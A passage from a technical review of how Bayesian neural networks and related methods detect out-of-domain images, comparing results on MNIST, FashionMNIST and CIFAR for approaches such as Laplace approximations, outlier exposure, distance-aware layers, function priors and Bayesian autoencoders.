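| Unaltered | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Altered brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |

The three networks were almost equally accurate on normal digits, but with noise added, the one closest to the exact posterior lost more than half of its accuracy. A further experiment supports the proposed cause. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise only along the 50 directions in which MNIST images vary least, it harmed the BNN but hardly affected the ordinary network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

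A noisy 7 is still a 7, so random weights do harm there. A garment has no correct digit label, and the same random weights could help by making the sampled networks disagree. If the weights have a prior standard deviation of s, and a garment lights always-black pixels with brightnesses x₁, …, x_m, these pixels add the following standard deviation to the input of each hidden unit:

s √(x₁² + … + x_m²)

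With s = 0.1 and 20 such pixels at half brightness, this is 0.22. It is zero for every training digit.

Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, not disagreement, so applying their results to FashionMNIST is an inference. One of their proofs makes this inference more plausible. As an always-black pixel gets brighter, each sampled network's choice of class eventually depends only on its weights, not the rest of the image, provided one class is clearly ahead in that limit. Networks with different random weights could then choose different classes, each with high confidence. Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so a garment image may never get bright enough for this to happen.

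### Which networks keep this variation

The proof covers not only black pixels but any linear combination of pixels that stays constant across the training set, such as the difference between two pixels that always have equal brightness. The matching combination of weights keeps its prior spread, which affects the predictions when an image breaks the pattern.

The same result holds for normalised images, in which a black pixel is no longer zero. Under the exact posterior, the variation remains because a combination of the pixel's weight and the bias still follows the prior. Mean-field inference can't represent such combinations, so it keeps the full variation only for pixels that are exactly zero. This is consistent with its intermediate accuracy on noisy digits.

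Izmailov and colleagues expect the effect to be much weaker in dropout, SWAG and ensembles, because all three start from ordinary training, where weight decay shrinks the undetermined weights. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across the whole image, so they have no weight for an individual pixel. They have undetermined directions only if some combination of pixels is constant in every small patch of the training images.

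Earlier experiments offer some indirect support. Kurle and colleagues' BALI, which fits a joint normal distribution to each layer's weights, should keep the variation on always-black pixels, whereas dropout should not. That would fit BALI's clear advantage over dropout after training on digits, an advantage that disappeared after training on clothing. Immer and colleagues' linearised Laplace approximation helped a fully connected network trained on digits much more than a convolutional one, although the latter had little room to improve.

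Laurent and colleagues' results show that this can't be the only source of disagreement. Their network had 392 parameters, too few to give each of an image's 784 pixels its own weight, but an ensemble of ten such networks still had the best FPR95 in their comparison.

A simple, direct test would be to blacken every garment pixel that is black in all the training digits and recompute the mutual information with a trained digit network. If the mutual information drops sharply, much of the detector's success comes from the margin and would disappear on unfamiliar images whose margins are also black.

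### What this predicts for the reverse direction

A network trained on clothing should benefit much less. Garments extend to the edge of the frame, and different types reach different parts of it, so there should be few pixels that are black in every training image. Digits also leave most of the margin black, so any uncertain weights the clothing network has near the edge are mostly multiplied by zero.

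Brightness also makes digits harder to detect when the network is trained on FashionMNIST. With unscaled pixels, a typical digit's average squared pixel value is only 54% of a garment's, so random variation in the first-layer weights has less effect on the digit. Normalising with the FashionMNIST constants nearly removes this difference, because the average squared values become 0.96 for digits and 1 for clothing.

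The available results fit this prediction. Immer and colleagues' linearised fully connected network had an AUROC of 0.970 when trained on digits and 0.907 when trained on clothing. But a clothing network is also less certain about its own test images, which would lower the AUROC even if the margin had no effect. The AUROC of 0.907 also shows that detection can work fairly well without many always-black pixels, so something else must distinguish digits from clothing, such as uncertainty that all the sampled networks share.

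### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that an ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves ever farther from the training data in almost any direction. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. If an image is multiplied by a growing number δ, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to δ, so the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1.

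Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that a normal distribution over the weights prevents this in classifiers with two classes. If the logit has mean m and variance v across sampled networks, the averaged confidence is approximately:

sigmoid(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

Far from the data, the mean grows like aδ and the standard deviation like bδ. The δ cancels, so the expression inside the sigmoid approaches about 1.6 a/b. Confidence therefore levels off below 100%, but the limit can still be high. It is 96% if a/b is 2 and 69% if a/b is 0.5. The guarantee that confidence levels off below 100% holds even if only the last layer's weights are uncertain, which is the "just a bit" in the paper's title.

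The proof doesn't cover ten classes, so Kristiadi and colleagues tested that case by experiment. This table is for a convolutional network trained on MNIST, with several versions of the Laplace approximation. The last column uses random noise images multiplied by 2,000:

| Method | Mean top probability, digits | Mean top probability, garments | AUROC, garments | AUROC, distant noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
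| Ordinary network | 99.2% | 66.3% | 0.974 | 0.001 |
| Laplace, last layer | 98.4% | 56.0% | 0.982 | 0.096 |
| Laplace, independent weights | 84.5% | 42.5% | 0.963 | 0.537 |
| Laplace with KFAC | 92.9% | 39.9% | 0.986 | 0.973 |

KFAC almost completely solved the problem with distant noise. The last-layer version still gave that noise an average top probability of 99.9%, although it worked much better for networks trained on colour photographs. Being Bayesian only in the last layer is therefore not always enough.

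The best Bayesian version improved the AUROC on garments by just 0.012. Treating all the weights as independent made the network much less confident about garments, but also less confident about digits, so detection became slightly worse.

The theory has little bearing on garment images because they aren't far away in this sense. Based on average squared pixel values, a typical garment is only about 1.4 times as far from a black image as a typical digit. Multiplying an image's pixel values by 2,000 produces values no camera or scanner could record. The results are more relevant to inputs without a fixed range, such as unscaled sensor readings.

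### Building distance into the prior

One response to D'Angelo and Henning is to choose a prior that makes uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. Their own paper does this using a wide network with cosine activations. Its kernel is close to the RBF kernel, and its uncertainty in the two-cluster problem looked the same as the RBF kernel's. But on digits and clothing, a cosine network with settings close to the RBF kernel had an AUROC of 0.973, below the ReLU network's 0.995.

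Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, keep the trained network and add a second source of variation. For each sampled network, they add random noise to the logits. The variance of the noise depends on how far the image's pixels and internal features are from their training averages. For one feature at a standardised distance z, the variance is:

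σ² |z|³ / 3

A feature's contribution to the variance grows with the cube of its distance from its average, so a feature three standard deviations away contributes 27 times as much as a feature one standard deviation away. The square of the mean logit grows only with the square of that distance, so confidence falls towards an equal probability for every class as the distance increases. The method needs no retraining and leaves the average logits unchanged.

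For a network trained on MNIST, the extension's added noise lowered FPR95, averaged over five out-of-domain datasets, from 24.8% with a last-layer Laplace approximation to 3.9%. An ensemble scored 23.0%. On CIFAR-10, the noise lowered FPR95 only from 29.8% to 29.6%, but choosing σ with the help of artificial outlier images lowered it to 24.2%.

This is a good result for digits, but it doesn't contradict D'Angelo and Henning, because the improvement comes from a distance measure that the designers added, not from the posterior over the original weights.

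Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior for the opposite purpose, to make BNNs more accurate on altered images. It gives the first-layer weights covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training pixels, α sets the scale and ε is a small number. A weight on an always-black pixel then has a variance of only ε. This prior improved the fully connected network's accuracy on noisy digits. If networks disagree about garments because of the black margin, the same prior should make garments harder to detect. The experiments measured accuracy under covariate shift, so they don't show whether it does.

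More general methods choose a distribution over functions, then look for a weight prior that produces it. D'Angelo and Henning point out that these methods enforce the desired behaviour only within a region the user specifies. Someone who wants high uncertainty on every unfamiliar image would have to describe all those images in advance.

### What more training data can remove

Li and colleagues object that as training data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the sampled networks agree more, even on unfamiliar images. With unlimited data, epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but out-of-domain images would still exist. They illustrate this with a last-layer Laplace approximation on a pretrained network that classified images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, it became worse at detecting out-of-domain images, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

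In Raina and Schmah's experiment, by contrast, the BNN detected garments better as the number of training digits grew. Its accuracy also improved, so greater certainty about digits may have outweighed any loss of disagreement about garments. That loss might only become visible with much larger training sets.

The always-black pixels are an exception to the argument, because a million more digits with black margins would leave the weights on those pixels exactly as uncertain as before. D'Angelo and Henning note that disagreement outside the training domain may persist even with unlimited data. They doubt that "epistemic" is the right word for it, since the term usually means uncertainty that more data can reduce.

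Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this doubt is justified. Suppose that every training input is 0 and its label is a fair coin toss. A hidden bit, also decided by a fair coin, determines the label at input 1. Observations at 0 give no information about that bit, however many there are, so the mutual information at input 1 stays at ln 2, its maximum for two classes. A single observation at 1 would reduce it to zero.

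Mutual information counts this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, but by the usual definition, epistemic uncertainty disappears with more training data. Because these conflict, Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove. The second part is more useful for detection because it remains however many in-domain images the network is trained on. For MNIST, removing it would require training images whose margins aren't blank.

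Young also questions whether disagreement within an ensemble measures epistemic uncertainty at all. In one of the two training regimes the paper analyses, the members' disagreement falls to zero, although the true mutual information stays positive. In the other, the members fit a fixed dataset exactly, and their disagreement on a new input depends on how large their random starting weights were.

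The black margin is an example of the second regime. Izmailov and colleagues note that without weight decay, the weights on always-black pixels stay at their starting values. Two ensembles with the same architecture and training digits could therefore show very different amounts of disagreement among their members about the same garment, only because one used weight decay or began with smaller weights.

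## Changing the training or the detector

A BNN's uncertainty on garments can depend on details such as the weight prior and the starting weights, so researchers have looked for more reliable ways to detect out-of-domain images. Some add such images to the training data. Others make uncertainty grow with distance from the training images, or train a separate model of the images themselves.

### Training on outliers

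BNNs are often worse than the best ordinary networks at detecting out-of-domain images. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022) suspected that this was because the ordinary networks had trained on outliers (examples of out-of-domain images) and the BNNs had not.

A common way to do this with an ordinary network is outlier exposure, which adds a cost for every outlier:

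−(1/10) [ln p(0) + … + ln p(9)]

The loss on an outlier is lowest, at 2.30, when each of the ten classes gets a probability of 0.1. If one class gets 0.991 and the others get 0.001 each, the loss is 6.22. Training therefore pushes predictions on outliers towards equal probabilities for all classes.

Bayes' theorem needs a likelihood, and not every cost can serve as one. Kristiadi and colleagues tried four ways to provide it:

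- None class: the network gets an eleventh output, and every outlier has the label "none of these".
- Soft labels: every label is a list of ten probabilities. An outlier's label gives 0.1 to each class. The likelihood comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such lists.
- Mixed labels: outliers have soft labels, but in-domain images keep their ordinary labels and likelihood. This avoids a numerical problem with soft labels, because the Dirichlet formula takes the logarithm of each label probability and an ordinary label contains nine zeros.
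- Outlier exposure as a likelihood: each outlier appears ten times in the training data, once with each label. Up to a constant factor, this gives the same cost as outlier exposure.

They trained on equal numbers of in-domain images and outliers, which were shrunken ImageNet photographs. The table gives FPR95 for a Laplace approximation with independent weights and for three non-Bayesian methods. In-domain images appear to be the positives, as in Liang and colleagues' work, so FPR95 would be the share of out-of-domain images accepted as in-domain.

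| Method | Trained on digits, tested on clothing | Trained on digits, tested on letters | Trained on clothing, tested on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 11.8% | 35.6% | 73.5% |
| Ensemble of five | 5.3% | 30.4% | 65.8% |
| Ordinary, outlier exposure | 0.0% | 26.4% | 38.5% |
| Laplace, no outliers | 12.0% | 35.8% | 72.2% |
| Laplace, none class | 0.2% | 30.6% | 25.6% |
| Laplace, soft labels | 0.0% | 12.6% | 11.5% |
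| Laplace, mixed labels | 0.1% | 26.8% | 38.9% |
| Laplace, outlier exposure | 0.0% | 26.7% | 39.9% |

Outliers helped in every column, and no variant lowered the Laplace network's accuracy on digits or clothing by more than 0.2 percentage points. The Bayesian part contributed little, because the Laplace approximation and the ordinary network had similar results both without outliers and with outlier exposure. Soft labels did much better, but the comparison doesn't include an ordinary network with soft labels, so the labels alone may explain the gain.

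Bayesian inference may still help beyond the region that the outliers cover. In a two-dimensional example, the ordinary network with outlier exposure was overconfident far from the data, and the BNNs were less overconfident there.

Soft labels did worse on colour photographs. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 with soft labels had an average FPR95 of 38.5% over six test sets, compared with 20.1% for those with the none class. On CIFAR-100, soft labels cut accuracy from 76.6% to 72.3%. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore prefer the none class overall, although its confidence was less reliable than that of the other variants on artificially corrupted photographs. They suggest that corruption makes an image look more like an outlier, which moves probability to the none class. A digit network might reject a smudged but readable 7 for the same reason.

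### When the outliers are the wrong ones

A network trained on outliers may learn to recognise only those outliers. *Machine Learning* (2025) makes this point about any detector trained on labelled outliers, which works only if the assumed outliers are realistic. If a researcher trained a digit network with garments as the outliers, detecting more garments would be ordinary classification, and success would reveal little about how well the network detects letters.

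Training on photographs helped the clothing network detect digits, even though photographs look little like handwriting. The benefit was smaller for letters. The none class reduced the Laplace network's FPR95 on letters by only about 5 percentage points, and it made almost no difference in a network with a mean-field last layer (34.5% without outliers and 34.7% with them).

Out-of-domain photographs similar to the training images were even harder to detect. The Laplace network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100 had an FPR95 of 61.4% without outliers in training and between 57.9% and 62.2% with them. An ensemble trained without outliers did better, at 52.5%. Combining the two approaches by adding the none class to an ensemble reduced its average FPR95 over the six CIFAR-10 test sets from 32.3% to 17.0%.

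Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that suitable outliers may be hard to find for specialised tasks such as medical analysis. They instead made noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images, blurring the result and rescaling its contrast. With this noise as the outliers, the none class lowered the Laplace network's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 53.6% to 26.4%. That average slightly overstates the improvement, because one of the six test sets contains the same kind of noise. When the training set was house numbers, using the noise with soft labels raised average FPR95 from 17.1% to 93.7%.

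### Outliers as images without a clear label

Wang and Aitchison, in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, derive a likelihood for outliers from the way people build datasets. In their model, S annotators label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If p(y) is the probability that one annotator chooses class y, then:

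P(all choose y) = p(y)^S

P(they disagree) = 1 − [p(0)^S + … + p(9)^S]

They set S, the number of annotators, to 10. If each annotator has a 99% chance of choosing the right digit and the rest of the probability is spread thinly over the other digits, the chance of disagreement is about 10%. It rises to about 65% if each annotator has a 90% chance of being right. When all ten digits are equally likely, disagreement is almost certain.

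An outlier's likelihood is the probability that the annotators disagree about it. This works like adding an extra class that needs no weights of its own. One learned constant corrects for the number of outliers in the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues gave their "none" class separate weights because earlier research had found that this worked better.

Under the model, aleatoric uncertainty can be a sensible signal that an image is out of domain, because people who had to say which digit a shoe is would choose at random, however well they could see it. But they would also disagree about a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, so the method cannot distinguish ambiguous digits from garments.

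Wang and Aitchison tested the method on colour photographs, with ImageNet photographs as the training outliers and predictive entropy as the score. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on house numbers was 0.904 for a BNN without outliers, 0.933 for an ordinary network with outlier exposure and 0.973 for their method, a BNN trained with outliers. For CIFAR-100 the figures were 0.810, 0.779 and 0.897. Here their method clearly beat the ordinary network with outlier exposure, but the two also used different likelihoods.

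### Building in distance

A distance-aware output layer needs no outliers. It stores a centre e_k for each class and compares it with the image's internal features f(x):

score_k = exp(−‖f(x) − e_k‖² / (2ℓ²))

With ℓ = 1, features at a distance of 1 from a centre score 0.61, and features at a distance of 3 score 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, the ten scores don't have to add up to one, so a shoe can get a low score for every digit. DUQ, the non-Bayesian detector mentioned earlier, works this way.

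The output layer measures distances between features, not images. If the earlier layers give an image of trousers the same features as an image of the digit 1, no output layer can separate them. Designers therefore constrain the earlier layers so that different images keep different features. This may be why Mukhoti and colleagues' feature density worked much better with a constrained ResNet-18 than with LeNet.

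The prior can also make a BNN's uncertainty sensitive to distance from the training data. The usual approach is to match the prior to a Gaussian process with a kernel such as the RBF, whose uncertainty grows away from the data. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) adjusts the weight prior and the activation function until networks drawn from the prior behave like functions drawn from a chosen Gaussian process. Learning the activation function alone was generally not enough, but learning it together with the weight prior gave a much closer match. The comparison used functions with 1 and 16 inputs, far fewer than the 784 pixels of a digit image. It measured how well the priors matched and did not test detection.

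### Why a function prior needs chosen images

A function prior describes the network's output for every possible image. With 256 grey levels, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a program can check only a few of them. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) specifies the prior through a finite measurement set of inputs x₁, …, x_m and the joint distribution of the function's values there:

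p(h(x₁), …, h(x_m))

The program can then compare the BNN's outputs on those inputs with this distribution and adjust the BNN to reduce the difference.

A good match on the measurement set doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. Suppose the network is f(x) = wx, the target prior has a variance of 1 at every input, and the measurement set contains only x = 1. Giving w a variance of 1 produces a perfect match there, but the variance of f(x) is then 9 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 0.

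If the measurement set contains only digits, a function prior does little to constrain what a flexible network predicts for an image of a shoe. Function priors therefore have much the same problem as outlier training, because someone has to guess what the unfamiliar images will look like.

Recent research on function priors gives little direct evidence about detecting out-of-domain images. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) gives a BNN a Gaussian process prior with two RBF kernels, but uses the network to infer simulator parameters. Its training procedure also down-weights the prior, which may weaken the behaviour the prior was chosen to produce.

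A Gaussian process may not be the right target for images. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that convenient weight priors already turn large BNNs into Gaussian processes, which can't learn features in successive layers. Its method instead learns the prior from related tasks, which for a digit network might be other handwriting datasets. This removes the need to choose a kernel but requires more data.

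### Generative models prefer digits

A generative model trained on clothing can assign a higher likelihood to digits than to clothing, even though it should give unfamiliar images a low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this difference can be.

After training on FashionMNIST, Glow, a normalizing flow that computes the likelihood of an image, averaged 2.958 bits per pixel on new garments and 1.833 on digits. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over 784 pixels the difference is 882 bits, so a typical digit had a likelihood about 10²⁶⁵ times that of a typical garment. Two other generative models, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, also gave digits higher likelihoods.

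A model can assign higher likelihood to out-of-domain images even when it describes its training data perfectly. Suppose every training pixel follows an independent normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Images from another source have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, so their pixel values tend to lie closer to the peak of the training distribution. Their average log-likelihood is higher than that of the training images by 0.375 per pixel, or 294 for an image of 784 pixels.

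Nalisnick and colleagues use this argument to explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 prefers house numbers, which have a similar mean and a smaller variance. It fits digits and clothing less neatly because digits are also darker on average. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a more general formula. For training distribution P, out-of-domain distribution Q and model M, the average log-likelihood of P minus that of Q is:

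KL(Q ‖ M) − KL(P ‖ M) + H(Q) − H(P)

H(P) and H(Q) are the entropies of the training and out-of-domain image distributions. If the training images are much more varied than the out-of-domain ones, H(Q) − H(P) can be negative enough to outweigh the other terms, in which case the out-of-domain images have the higher average likelihood.

*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) found the problem mainly in models built from convolutions and coupling layers, such as Glow. Flows built from fully connected networks were less affected, and a single normal distribution with a full covariance matrix was competitive with modern models. The paper also showed that digits and garments are linearly separable, so thresholding one weighted sum of the pixels can tell them apart.

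*Bayesian Autoencoders* traces the failure of autoencoders to the formula for the likelihood. If an autoencoder reconstructs a pixel x as x̂, the Bernoulli log-likelihood is:

x ln x̂ + (1 − x) ln(1 − x̂)

With perfect reconstruction, a black or white pixel scores 0 and a mid-grey pixel scores −0.69. Digits have large black areas, so they can outscore garments even when they are reconstructed less accurately. Replacing this formula with a Gaussian likelihood, which is equivalent to using the squared error, raised the AUROC of an ordinary autoencoder trained on clothing from 0.230 to 0.978.

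### Disagreement between generative models

Averaging likelihoods over several models doesn't solve the problem. When Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers still had higher likelihoods than the training images. In *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) therefore measured how much likelihoods differ between models.

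One method uses a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the image and a decoder reconstructs it. The method samples many decoders with a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that uses small batches of data. For each image, it weights each decoder by its share of the total likelihood and computes the disagreement score D from these weights. Raina later adapted this score to logits.

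If two models give an image log-likelihoods of −1,000 and −1,005, their weights are 0.993 and 0.007. D is then 1.01, close to its minimum of 1, which indicates that the models strongly disagree. Log-likelihoods of −500 and −505 give the same D, so high overall likelihoods no longer give digits an advantage.

With clothing as the training set and digits as the out-of-domain set, D had an AUROC of 0.904 with a fixed encoder and 0.921 when the encoder was also sampled. Plain likelihood had 0.557, and the best of three earlier corrections had 0.617. When two kinds of clothing were left out of training and used as the out-of-domain set, D had an AUROC of 0.693 with a fixed encoder and 0.683 with sampled ones. The method is therefore much weaker when unfamiliar images resemble the training set.

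Glazunov and Zarras (2022), in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?*, tested more ways to sample the decoder and ran the experiment in both directions. They also tried a simpler score, the standard deviation of the log-likelihoods. These are the AUROCs for 200 decoders sampled from a mean-field posterior:

| Score | Trained on clothing, tested on digits | Trained on digits, tested on clothing | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on house numbers |
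|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 0.404 | 1.000 | 0.597 |
| Disagreement, D | 0.964 | 0.990 | 0.812 |
| Standard deviation | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

The average likelihood appeared to work perfectly for the model trained on digits, but not for the one trained on clothing. The standard deviation did well for both models, but its performance depended heavily on the approximate posterior. With SWAG, its AUROC for the clothing model fell to 0.199, far below chance.

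Detecting out-of-domain images with generative models remains an open problem. According to *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), these models still do worse than dedicated discriminative ones. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that most corrections discard information by reducing a model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method uses likelihoods from every part of the model, but it tests batches of images and doesn't solve the problem of judging a single image.

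Kim and Yoon's solution adds noise to each image before a flow computes its likelihood. A pretrained network measures the image's greatest similarity λ to the training images, and the noise has standard deviation (1 − λ)α, where α sets the overall strength. An image with a similarity of 0.6 gets eight times as much noise as one with 0.95, which lowers its likelihood. The method corrected the likelihood ordering on ten pairs of datasets, but it worked about as well when the flow received only the noise. The useful information therefore seems to come from the pretrained network, so a fair test would compare the method with using λ directly as the score.

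### Data, computing cost and gain

The table compares methods trained on images of clothing and tested on images of digits. The starting AUROC comes from the Laplace network without outliers in the first two rows and from likelihood-based scores in the others.

| Method | Source | Extra data | Extra computing | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, none class | Kristiadi and colleagues | Outlier photographs | Twice as many images per training step | 0.803 | 0.942 |
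| Laplace, soft labels | Kristiadi and colleagues | Outlier photographs | Twice as many images per training step | 0.803 | 0.982 |
| Autoencoder, squared error | *Bayesian Autoencoders* | None | One separate autoencoder | 0.230 | 0.978 |
| Bayesian autoencoder, D | Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | None | A separate model with many sampled encoders and decoders | 0.557 | 0.921 |
| Bayesian autoencoder, standard deviation | Glazunov and Zarras | None | Up to five times the training time of an ordinary one, and 200 decoders per image | 0.404 | 0.996 |

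The function priors described above have no comparable result. They need measurement images and additional fitting. A distance-aware output layer needs no extra data but usually requires retraining the classifier. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig's earlier method, which adds distance-dependent noise to the logits, does not require retraining.

The gains for autoencoders are large mostly because plain likelihood did so poorly to begin with. The squared-error autoencoder is still a useful baseline, because it reached 0.978 without outliers or Bayesian inference. It is less promising for colour photographs, since *Bayesian Autoencoders* could not get good results when training on CIFAR-10 and testing with house numbers as the out-of-domain images.
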